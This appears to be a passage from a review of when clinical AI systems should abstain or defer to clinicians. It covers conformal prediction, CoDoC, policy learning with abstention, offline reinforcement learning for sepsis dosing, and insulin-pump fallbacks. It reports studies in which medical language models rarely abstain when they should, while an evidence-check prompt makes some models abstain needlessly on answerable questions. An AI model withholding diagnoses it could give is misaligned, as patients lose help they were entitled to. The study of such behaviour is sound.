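3. For a new case, include every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

The resulting set *C*(*x*) satisfies

P(right answer is in *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − *α*.

The system answers if the set contains exactly one option and abstains otherwise. The method's main advantage over Chow's rule is that its guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although a poor model produces larger sets.

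But the guarantee is an average over all patients. If the hospital calibrates its complication model on its 9,200 past patients and chooses an 85% guarantee, the cut-off is 0.105. Every common patient gets the set "no complication", and every kidney patient gets an empty set. The guarantee holds because the sets contain the right answer for 87.6% of patients overall, but they contain it for none of the kidney patients. If the hospital chooses a 90% guarantee, the cut-off rises to 0.895 and every patient's set contains both answers, so the system abstains for everyone.

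The guarantee also requires new patients to resemble the calibration cases. In a closed loop, the system's advice can change which treatments patients receive and how they fare, so an old calibration may no longer be valid.

### Learning to defer

All these rules consider only how good the model is. If the clinician who takes over is no better, abstaining achieves nothing. Learning to defer adds an estimate of the clinician's accuracy. In its simplest form, the system defers when

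P(clinician is wrong | *x*) + *c* < P(model is wrong | *x*),

where *c* is the cost of the clinician's time. If the model has a 10% chance of error, the clinician 4% and *c* is 3 points, the system defers. If the clinician's chance of error is 12%, the system keeps the case even though it is unsure.

The best-known medical example is CoDoC, an add-on to existing diagnostic models developed by researchers at Google and its partners. The preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) first described it. Each training case must include the model's confidence score, the clinician's reading and the correct diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. CoDoC then estimates, for each score, whether the model or the clinician is more often right. Searching directly for the best cut-offs fails on small datasets because many cut-offs fit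 equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimates first, which usually leaves one clear range of scores where it should defer to the clinician.

On UK breast screening records, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% compared with the usual two human readers, while finding as many cancers and reducing clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it cut false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial AI systems. With the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have improved results significantly.

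These figures come entirely from historic data. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the work theoretical and say the team did not test it in real clinics. The results therefore assume that clinicians would read deferred cases exactly as they had before. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) identifies the same assumption in learning to defer generally, which treats the human as a fixed decision maker who does not learn.

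Later work, some of it listed in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), covers choosing among several experts, resisting adversarial inputs and, most important for treatment, deferring when there is hidden confounding.

### Why treatment needs different rules

Every rule above depends on counting a model's wrong answers. A biopsy can show that the model's diagnosis was right and the clinician's wrong, but no test can do this for a choice between drugs A and B, because nobody can observe the same patient on both. Developers therefore can't count the model's wrong recommendations.

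Propensity weights are a partial substitute. If each kidney patient who has a complication on B counts as 20 and everyone else in the group counts as 0, the average over the group is an estimate of B's complication rate, but these values are useless as labels for individual patients.

One simple treatment rule, which needs no labels, is to recommend a drug only if the interval for the treatment effect excludes zero. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* uses this rule with an interval that allows for sampling error, poor overlap and a chosen amount of hidden confounding. In tests with simulated outcomes and one hidden characteristic, the share of wrong recommendations fell as the system deferred more cases, and accounting for each source of uncertainty helped identify which cases to defer. *B-Learner* (2023) applies the same rule but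 estimates the interval differently.

At the hospital, the rule would recommend B to common patients if hidden confounding is no stronger than Γ = 1.1, and abstain at Γ = 1.2. It would abstain for kidney patients at any value of Γ, because their interval of −9 to 29 points includes zero. Yet if there is no confounding and every effect was equally plausible beforehand, there is about an 84% chance that B is better for them. Whether that is enough to recommend B depends on the consequences if B is worse, which the rule does not take into account.

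Deferring to clinicians is particularly attractive here because they may see what the records lack. If doctors gave B to patients who looked fitter, the records are biased, but the doctors also had information that is missing from the model's data. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) builds on this with a method that learns which cases to send to clinicians and which to an algorithm, assigns a cost to each clinician's decision, and allows for hidden confounding up to a set limit. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) also presents a method for learning how to divide treatment decisions, with a version for when new patients differ from past ones.

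### Policy learning with abstention

A treatment policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each kind of patient. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn a policy that can also abstain. The method compares whole policies, without estimating the treatment effect for each patient, and abstains where two good policies assign different treatments.

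The outcome *Y* runs from 0 to 1, with higher values better. For the hospital it is 1 if the patient has no complication. When the policy abstains, it earns the average of the two treatments plus a bonus *p*:

reward for abstaining = [*Y*(A) + *Y*(B)]/2 + *p*.

This is the result of tossing a coin between the drugs, plus *p*. If *τ* is the treatment effect, then on average

- the better drug earns the average of the two plus |*τ*|/2
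- abstaining earns the average of the two plus *p*.

So abstaining pays when *p* > |*τ*|/2, or |*τ*| < 2*p*. With a bonus of 0.01, it pays when the drugs differ by less than 2 percentage points. (The paper's informal explanation mentions effects smaller than *p*, which is a stricter condition than the formula needs.)

The method has five steps:

1. Split the records into two halves.
2. On one half, estimate the value of every policy under consideration, using propensity weights, and find the best.
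3. Keep all the policies that are nearly as good. The tolerance is wider when there are fewer patients, when overlap is poorer, and for policies that differ more from the best one.
4. Turn each of these into an abstaining policy, which gives the best policy's recommendation wherever the two agree and abstains wherever they disagree.
5. On the other half, choose the abstaining policy with the highest value, counting the bonus.

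The best policy also stays on the list in its original form, so the method can decide not to abstain at all.

Sawarni and colleagues prove a limit on regret, which is how far the chosen policy falls short of the best policy that never abstains. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

*V*(*π*\*) − *V*⁽*ᵖ*⁾(*π̃*) ≲ [*d* log(*n*/*d*) + log(1/*δ*)] / (*p n κ*²).

Here *V*(*π*\*) is the value of the best policy under consideration, and *V*⁽*ᵖ*⁾(*π̃*) is the value of the chosen policy, including the bonus. The number of patients is *n*, *d* measures how complex the policies are, and *κ* is a lower bound on the propensity of either drug. The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant", so the formula shows how regret changes but doesn't give the number of patients a hospital needs.

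Doubling the number of patients roughly halves the limit on regret. Without abstention, halving the usual limit takes about four times as many patients. A smaller bonus weakens the guarantee. Poor overlap also weakens it, and very quickly: the limit is 100 times as high with *κ* = 0.05, as in the kidney group, as with *κ* = 0.5. If the hospital has to estimate the propensities, as it usually would, the limit gains another term for errors in those estimates.

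### The method at the invented hospital

The hospital has two patient groups and two drugs, so there are four possible policies. The bonus for abstaining, *p*, is 1 point. In the common group, drug B is 3 points better than the other drug, which is more than 2*p*, so the method recommends B if both halves of the records show that advantage.

Suppose each half contains 95 kidney patients on A and five on B, and 20 of A's 38 complications fall in the first half. The answer then depends on which half happens to contain B's only complication.

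| Where B's complication falls | First half: A, B | Second half: A, B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half | 21%, 0% | 19%, 20% | Abstain |
| First half | 21%, 20% | 19%, 0% | Recommend B |

In both cases B looks better in the first half, so the best policy gives B to everyone. A policy that gives A to kidney patients is nearly as good. They make up only 2% of patients, so the average complication rates under the two policies differ by less than half a point. Abstaining is therefore an option for them. The final step uses five patients on B to compare abstaining with recommending B. The method abstains if one of them had a complication and recommends B if none did, because B then appears to prevent 19 complications per 100 patients.

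Where one patient lands in a random split therefore determines what every later kidney patient is told. The proof still holds because it concerns average results across all patients, and a mistake affecting 2% of them barely changes the average. A hospital that cares about rare groups would need an extra check in the last step, such as an interval for each group.

### Overlap, confounding and the real fallback

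The method's assumptions are least likely to hold where abstention is most needed. It requires every kind of patient to have a known minimum probability, above zero, of receiving each drug. If all kidney patients had received A, the weights for B would involve dividing by zero, and the guarantee would not apply. The hospital would have to identify such groups first and use a separate rule to abstain for them.

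The method also assumes no hidden confounding. It detects weak evidence through disagreement between good policies, but confounding biases every policy's estimated value. If doctors in the common group gave B to fitter patients, the policies that favour B would all look good and agree with one another, so the system would recommend B instead of abstaining. Adding data from more patients would make this mistake more certain.

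Another problem is that the reward treats abstaining as a coin toss between the drugs, whereas in practice patients usually get whatever their doctors would have chosen. In the common group, where half receive each drug, the two are equivalent. In the kidney group 95% receive A, so by the hospital's estimates usual care leads to complications in 19.5% of patients, compared with 15% for the coin toss. If B actually harms these patients, with a true complication rate of 29%, usual care is safer, at 20.5% against 24.5%. The reward can therefore make abstaining look better or worse than it is.

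Sawarni and colleagues offer a variant that follows an existing baseline policy wherever the learned policy abstains. The developers try several bonuses and test each combined policy on separate records, adopting one only if it beats the baseline with high confidence. In simulations with at least 1,000 patients, the variant found improvements more often than rival methods and wrongly adopted a worse policy no more than 5% of the time. With 500 or fewer patients, a simpler method that never abstains did better. The simulations used only invented data.

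This test still measures the average. Suppose the combined policy gives B to everyone at the hospital. For every 9,000 common patients, it prevents 135 complications compared with usual care. If B's true complication rate in kidney failure is 29%, the policy also causes 17 more complications among 200 kidney patients, but it would probably still pass the test.

### Whether medical language models abstain

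Language models usually have no explicit rule for abstaining from clinical questions, so researchers have to test how they behave. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models, all now old, more than 35,000 questions that lacked an answer. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details, the models almost never abstained when they should have. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it.

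Machcha and colleagues removed key facts from medical exam questions and added an option to abstain. Human annotators judged that abstaining was right for 78% of the altered questions they labelled. The model abstained on only 13% of those questions. When it did abstain, it was right 71% of the time. These percentages could have come from as few as 49 questions, with the model abstaining correctly on five of the 38 that called for it. Across all the models tested, adding the option to abstain raised uncertainty more than removing the facts did.

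*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood et al., 2026) replaced the right answer in 500 medical questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option 38% of the time and the newer GPT-5 19%. However, GPT-5 made fewer confident errors, with 19% of its responses wrong at a stated confidence above 80%, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. The test is flawed because the questions still contain all the facts, so a knowledgeable model could reasonably treat the information as sufficient and the right option as missing.

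A sounder test first checks that an expert would abstain. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026), a neuroradiologist looked at 30 brain scans with some slices removed and was unsure of every diagnosis. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to say "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient, its abstention rate on intact scans hardly changed, so the instruction didn't make it needlessly cautious on those scans.

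Other models react to such instructions very differently. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) asked four recent models to list what evidence was present and what was missing, judge whether the evidence was sufficient, and avoid a definite answer if it wasn't. Another language model judged which answers were unsafely overconfident. Afrasyab also measured how often the diagnosis was correct on questions with complete information.

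| Model | Overconfident, ordinary prompt | Overconfident, evidence check | Change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 27% | −2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% | 15% | −7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 6% | −10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 51% | −58 points |

Overall, overconfident answers fell from 49% to 25%, and correct diagnoses fell from 80% to 50%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, nearly all the lost diagnoses came from abstaining on questions it could have answered.

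The measured absolute rates of overconfidence are much too high. In one sample, the judge rated 44% of answers unsafe, while a majority of clinicians rated only 7% unsafe. With a different judge, the measured drop in overconfidence was 13 points instead of 25, and clinicians agreed with that judge in every disputed case they could assess. No clinician has checked the diagnosis scores. Afrasyab also founded the consultancy that paid for the study. The evidence that the prompt reduces overconfidence is good, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

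Newer models show the same weakness outside medicine. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1, on questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was included, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing it raised those rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. How often a model abstains is therefore a poor measure of whether it notices missing evidence.

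Most of these tests of medical models withhold facts about the patient. A learning health system also has to detect when too little is known about the treatment. For example, a model might ask for a missing kidney test result and still recommend treatment B, without detecting that hardly anyone with kidney failure has ever taken it.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold should reflect what happens if the recommendation is right, if it is wrong, and if the system gives none. Let *q* be the chance that the recommended drug is worse than the fallback. Let *G* be the gain over the fallback if the drug is better, *L* the loss if it is worse, and *W* the harm of any delay that abstaining causes. Recommending is the better choice when

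(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* > −*W*, or *q* < (*G* + *W*)/(*G* + *L*).

For kidney patients, *q* is about 16% if there is no hidden confounding. Suppose a complication from B is far more serious than one from A, so that a wrong switch does eight times as much harm as a right one does good (*G* = 1, *L* = 8). If patients can stay on A, abstaining causes no delay, so the limit on *q* is 1/9, or 11%, and the system should abstain. If abstaining means that an untreated patient waits hours for a specialist, and the wait does as much harm as a right switch does good (*W* = 1), the limit rises to 2/9, or 22%, and the system should recommend B on the same evidence.

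A single abstention threshold for a whole hospital is a poor idea because abstaining can have a higher cost in an emergency than in a routine visit. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows this cost to vary from case to case. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) sets a cost for deferring and a cap on the probability that the algorithm's choice leads to an outcome worse than the expert's by more than that cost. The system defers when the probability exceeds the cap. Clinicians may find this explicit limit on risk easier to discuss than a single combined score.

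The harm of delay has to be estimated from clinical data about the condition, but it can also depend on the abstention threshold. If a system refers 50 patients a day to a specialist who can see 20, the queue grows and each further abstention lengthens the wait. A threshold that was right for one patient can then be too cautious for the hospital as a whole, unless some referred patients can safely receive usual care while they wait.

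## Dosing policies and automatic fallback

The rules for a single choice between drugs A and B do not carry over directly to a series of doses. In intensive care, staff may adjust fluids and blood pressure drugs every few hours, and each dose changes the patient's condition at the next decision. If a system had an independent 2% chance of making a serious mistake at each decision, 23% of patients would suffer at least one over 13 decisions. In practice one mistake makes the next more likely, because a bad dose can put the patient in a condition that is rare in the records.

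Abstaining also becomes riskier once treatment has begun. A patient on a drug that maintains blood pressure may collapse if the drug suddenly stops, so when a system abstains partway through treatment, someone or something still has to set the next dose.

### Reinforcement learning from past records

Reinforcement learning is a way to learn a policy for a series of decisions from their eventual results. The state is the patient's recorded condition at one moment, the action is the dose, and the reward is a number that scores the result, such as +100 for survival. The value of a dose is the total reward that follows it on average:

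*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*).

Here *r* is the immediate reward for giving dose *a* in state *s*, and *V*(*s′*) is the value of the next state if the policy makes all later choices. The discount *γ* is usually just below 1, so later rewards count slightly less.

Suppose a high dose of fluid leaves 70% of patients stable and 30% with too much fluid, while a low dose leaves 50% stable and 50% with low blood pressure. If 90% of stable patients survive, compared with 60% of those with too much fluid and 80% of those with low blood pressure, overall survival is 81% with the high dose and 85% with the low dose. The low dose is better, even though it leaves fewer patients stable at the next decision.

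Learning doses by trial and error on patients would be dangerous, so developers usually train dosing policies on past records, which is known as offline reinforcement learning. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) finds that this retrospective work dominates the field and warns that a policy may recommend rare actions where the data support them least.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found that their learned policies for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively and many had died, so the algorithm gave a higher value to an option that almost nobody had tried.

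### The AI Clinician

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London and partner institutions published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for adults with sepsis. The team developed it on records of 17,083 admissions to one Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US hospitals.

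The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps and used 48 variables to sort patients into 750 states. Combining five fluid levels with five vasopressor levels gave 25 possible actions. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. They repeated this 500 times with different groupings of patients and kept the policy with the best lower confidence limit on its value.

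On the test records, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. It would have given vasopressor 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

The estimated gain is large enough to raise doubt. The discount was 0.99 per step and stays in the Boston data averaged about 14 steps, so a final reward of 100 would be worth about 87 at the start. On that basis, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% in the test records. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. In trials over the preceding decade, new sepsis treatments had consistently failed to reduce deaths.

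### Effective sample size

Estimating a policy's value from records of other people's decisions is known as off-policy evaluation. A common method extends the propensity weights for single treatments by multiplying one ratio per decision:

*w* = ∏ [P(new policy gives this dose | state) / P(doctors give this dose | state)].

If the new policy allows only one dose in each state, a patient's weight drops to zero the first time the doctors gave anything else. The effective sample size shows how much information remains:

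*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

This is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give an estimate of the same precision.

Suppose the invented hospital chooses between drugs A and B every day, and its doctors give the 9,000 common patients each drug half the time. The table shows the effective sample size for a policy that always gives B and for one that gives B with a 70% chance each day.

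| Decisions | Always B | B 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 7,759 |
| 5 | 281 | 4,285 |
| 10 | 9 | 2,040 |
| 13 | 1 | 1,307 |

After 13 decisions, about one patient out of 9,000 has received B every time, so the whole estimate depends on that patient's outcome. The kidney group runs out of such patients even sooner because doctors there choose B 5% of the time. About ten of 200 patients have received B after one decision, and probably none have received it both times after two.

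Using real patient records, Gottesman and colleagues found that only 25 of 3,855 test patients had received the treatment recommended at every step by a learned sepsis policy closely related to the AI Clinician. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always picked the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

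The AI Clinician's developers tried to keep more patients in the calculation by having their policy choose an action other than the recommended one 1% of the time. At the invented hospital, this would raise the effective sample size after 13 decisions only from 1.1 to 1.4. Every patient would be included, but nearly all would have negligible weights.

The remaining patients can also bias the result. Gottesman and colleagues found that under one estimator, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to beat every other policy, because the only patients who matched it were healthy enough to need neither. They also tested the argument that patients do best when their doses match a policy's advice. Random treatment and no treatment produced patterns similar to the learned policy's, since sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. The low mortality among patients whose doses matched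 the AI Clinician's advice is therefore weak evidence for that advice.

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) is the developers' reply to a critique by Jeter and colleagues, who had also found that giving no drugs seemed to outperform doctors' treatment. The developers agreed that this result came from selecting healthy patients, but argued that their own policy could not have benefited this way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also reported that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states where the rate was no higher than 5%. This shows some overlap at each step, but with a 5% match rate, almost no patients would still match the policy after several steps. The developers described the system as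 "nowhere near ready" for closed-loop use.

### Later studies of learned treatment policies

The AI Clinician has since moved closer to bedside use, but there is still no evidence that it helps patients. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment when assessing the system's safety. Such checks can catch obviously dangerous doses but cannot show that ordinary ones save lives. A registry entry, Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a plan to run the system in real time at the bedside in four UK intensive care units, following an earlier study in which off-duty clinicians saw its output. Another copy of the entry, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), gives a target of 64 patients and lists the study's status as unknown. The study is observational, and 64 patients would be far too few to detect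 a change in mortality.

In a larger retrospective study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) developed a reinforcement learning policy for a simpler decision, when to add vasopressin for patients already on the vasopressor norepinephrine. They trained it on 3,608 of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals and tested it on the rest. When doctors' decisions were similar to the policy's, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower. But in hospitals outside the training data, the policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. More than half of those patients would therefore have received a drug that their doctors withheld, possibly for reasons missing from the records. The team tested how strong hidden confounding would need to be to explain the result, but did not randomise patients. As the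 critical care physician Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician, in *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

An apparent gain can also come from incomplete adjustment for how ill patients were at the start, even when the records include that information. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies to choose clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Even with only two decisions per patient, the effective sample size was about 94, so Rhee used a second method, which fits a separate model of each policy's value. With a reward based on disability after three months and on early deterioration, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

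Rhee then subtracted from the reward the part that patients' condition at admission predicted. The gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. If the value model had adjusted fully for patients' initial condition, this subtraction would have lowered both policies' values equally and left the gap unchanged. The correction may also remove about a quarter of any real benefit, but that would explain only part of the three-quarters drop in the gain.

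A dosing policy can score well on average but give poor advice in difficult cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested another sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions overall, but 2.98 points lower among patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems. That shortfall could be due to chance, but the policy performed significantly worse, in the statistical sense, for these patients than for others. These scores also come from importance weights, so they have the weaknesses described above.

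The team then gave six complex written cases to 228 US critical care physicians, and a panel of five experts rated the possible treatments. The system's single recommendation was optimal in 32% of decisions. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47% of the time without advice and 56% of the time when they saw the recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. If the system had acted alone on these cases, it would have done worse than the physicians and caused harm.

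### Building caution into a dosing policy

Developers can make a policy more cautious by lowering the estimated value of actions that doctors rarely chose. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason: ordinary value learning on fixed records can assign wrongly high values to treatments with little data. The standard remedy is conservative Q-learning. For a single decision with a simple table of values, it amounts to

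cautious value = average result − *α* × [*π*(*a* | *x*)/*e*(*a* | *x*) − 1],

where *π* is the new policy's probability of giving the treatment, *e* is the propensity and *α* sets the strength of the penalty.

At the hypothetical hospital, 90% of kidney patients on B and 80% of those on A avoid complications. When *α* is 1 percentage point, a policy that always gives kidney patients B loses 19 points, which lowers its value to 71%. A policy that always gives them A loses almost nothing, so it scores higher. In the common group, both drugs lose 1 point and B still scores higher, at 90% to A's 87%.

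The penalty, like a propensity cut-off, depends on the share of patients who received a drug, not the number, so it can be large even for a drug that thousands have taken. A large enough estimated benefit can also outweigh a penalty. Zhao argues that clinical prohibitions should be hard limits, because an algorithm can trade off even a large negative reward against something else.

Another approach copies usual care wherever an action has too few records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) sets a minimum count, *N*, for each combination of state and action. If the count is below *N*, the new policy chooses that action exactly as often as doctors did. The algorithm assigns the remaining probability to the best of the well-tested actions. With high probability, the resulting policy is at most slightly worse than usual care. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*,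 so halving it requires quadrupling *N*.

In the kidney group, B has ten records, so a minimum of 50 records would prevent the policy from giving B more often. It would keep giving B to 5% of patients and A to 95%. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used a minimum of ten in its experiments. With that minimum, B would just qualify, and the policy could give it to everyone in the group.

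Copying usual care is also different from returning a patient to a doctor. If doctors gave B to the fittest 5% of kidney patients and did not record fitness, a system that gives B to a random 5% would use it as often as the doctors did but would not select the fittest patients. Both methods also keep the system in control, as does the ventilator policy in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2024), which uses conformal prediction to act more conservatively when a patient's state is unfamiliar.

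### Handing a case back midway

Zhao argues that uncertainty should determine whether a system recommends a treatment, gathers more information, limits its options or hands over to a person. A recent single-decision method by Sawarni and colleagues can abstain in favour of an expert or a trusted policy, but it doesn't account for what happens after the handover.

*SAFER* (2025) selects which patients in a treatment sequence receive a recommendation. It gives each patient a risk score, which is higher when two parts of its model disagree about the treatment, and uses conformal prediction to calculate a p-value. A small p-value is evidence that the score is below a chosen cut-off. The system ranks the *m* patients by p-value and finds the largest *k* for which

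*p*₍*k*₎ ≤ *kα*/*m*.

It then makes recommendations for the first *k* patients. Suppose there are ten patients, *α* is 10%, and the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.015 and 0.028, with the rest above 0.1. The system would make recommendations for three patients and leave the other seven to a fallback. On average, at most 10% of the patients it selects should have scores at or above the cut-off. But the score measures disagreement about the treatment label, so more than 10% of the recommendations could still be harmful. As with other conformal methods, the guarantee may also fail once the system's earlier doses have changed patients' condition.

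*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* decides when to hand over by comparing an immediate handover with letting the model choose one more dose and then deciding again. It works backwards from the end of treatment and repeats this comparison under many plausible models of how patients respond. Suppose drug B builds up in the body in kidney failure. Handing over today leads to complications in 10% of patients, while giving one more dose of B first leads to 14%. If the handover itself carries a penalty equivalent to 1 percentage point, the system should hand over today. If none of the complications would occur before tomorrow, a rule that looked only at the next day would wait too long.

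The method performed better than such rules on simulated and recorded data. But like other forms of learning to defer, it assumes that clinicians will act as they did in the past. The records come from patients whom clinicians treated throughout, so they may include few people in the condition that the model's doses have created.

*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), a design for managing chronic disease, sends each proposed action down one of three routes:

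- The system acts alone on low-risk tasks, such as refill reminders, if its confidence is high and the patient resembles those in its data.
- It shows a clinician moderately risky actions, such as a standard increase in medication, and goes ahead if the clinician doesn't reply in time.
- It waits for a clinician's decision if the risk is high, its confidence is low or the patient is unusual.

In the second route, a busy clinician's silence counts as consent, so a backlog of messages would increase the number of treatments that nobody has checked. The third route prevents this but can delay a dose the patient needs.

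Severity alone would be a poor trigger for any of these handovers. Sivaraman and colleagues found that the system performed about as well for patients with high severity scores as for everyone else, but significantly worse when the plausible treatments varied widely. A system can calculate that variation before it gives a dose, though the study did not test it as a trigger.

### Automated insulin delivery

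Automated insulin delivery systems already give doses without anyone approving each one. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the background flow of insulin from a pump. In most systems the user must still enter meals. These devices adapt mainly to their own user. Omnipod 5, for example, updates its estimate of the user's insulin needs each time the pump unit is changed, based on recent insulin use.

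The devices limit both the dose and how long automation can stay at its maximum or minimum rate. The MiniMed 670G, an early system, interrupted normal automation after four hours at its maximum rate or two and a half hours at its minimum, since either could mean a faulty sensor or a blocked tube. It then delivered a fixed "safe basal" rate for up to 90 minutes. If the user did not resolve the problem in that time, the pump returned to manual mode and the user's preprogrammed background rates.

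Omnipod 5 responds differently to missing data. After 20 minutes without sensor readings, it delivers insulin at the lower of the preset rate and its own adapted rate. This protects against an overdose, the more immediate danger, but too little insulin over many hours can also be dangerous for someone with type 1 diabetes.

Trials of insulin algorithms provide better evidence about average glucose control than about these handovers. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* randomised 149 adults with type 2 diabetes to doses from an AI advisory system or from senior physicians. A review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, reports that over five days patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the AI and 73.6% with the physicians. The interval for the difference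 was −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, which was enough to show that the AI was not meaningfully worse. This average would barely change if a few patients had dangerous glucose levels for an hour after a handover.

Evidence for reinforcement learning is more limited. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L in 16 patients, with no severe low-glucose episodes. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from ordinary hospital care.

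### Requirements for a fallback

Insulin pumps have two advantages over a sepsis system. The effect of a dose can be measured within hours, and the pump has a preset rate to return to. Designers of other dosing systems have to create an equivalent of that rate by specifying in advance, for each drug, which dose continues after the system abstains, for how long, and who takes over. An instruction to take no action until a clinician responds is clear when the decision is whether to start a new medicine. For an infusion already running, the same instruction could mean continuing the last dose or stopping the drug, and the wrong interpretation could kill the patient.

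The fallback also has to be available immediately. The physicians in the sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds to decide on a written case already in front of them. A doctor who has to leave another patient will take longer, and if a software fault affects a whole ward, there may not be enough doctors to take over every case. The equipment therefore needs an interim dose that does not depend on the failed model or sensor.

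Finally, the fallback has to be safe for a patient who switches to it partway through treatment. Suppose the hospital's fallback for kidney patients is drug A. Its records include 190 kidney patients who took A from the start, but perhaps none who switched to A after three days on B. The hospital can't tell from those 190 patients whether A is safe while B is still in the body. Before the system gave its first dose of B, specialists would have to determine whether the switch is safe and whether it needs a gap between drugs, a lower dose or extra monitoring. If the switch becomes unsafe after the third day, the system has to move the patient to the fallback by then, even if its confidence in the next dose is still high.

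## What clinicians do when the system abstains

When a system abstains, a clinician often decides instead. Most designs, including CoDoC, assume that clinicians who know the system has abstained will decide exactly as they would if it did not exist. If the abstention changes their decisions, performance estimates based on old records are wrong.

### The study of 259 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested the assumption on clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of these. They rated the likelihood of each cause and chose among antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. The descriptions came from 45 real patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed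 each record to determine the diagnosis.

A model made three predictions per patient, 135 in all, and was right 75% of the time. The researchers picked out 28 predictions on which it was right only 10% of the time. Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of those 28. The second group first had to correctly answer a question checking that they understood the message implied nothing about the diagnosis.

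The table gives the treatment results for the conditions behind those 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | System abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The drop from 62% to 50% is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Abstaining prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the bad predictions. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% is statistically significant. The remaining 7-point gap in accuracy could be due to chance.

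The first version of the paper, posted in August 2025, made abstention look better than the latest version does. It reported accuracy of 66% without AI, 56% with inaccurate AI and 64% with abstention. It also reported relative increases of 18% in missed diagnoses and 35% in missed treatments compared with no AI. These match the latest figures, in which missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

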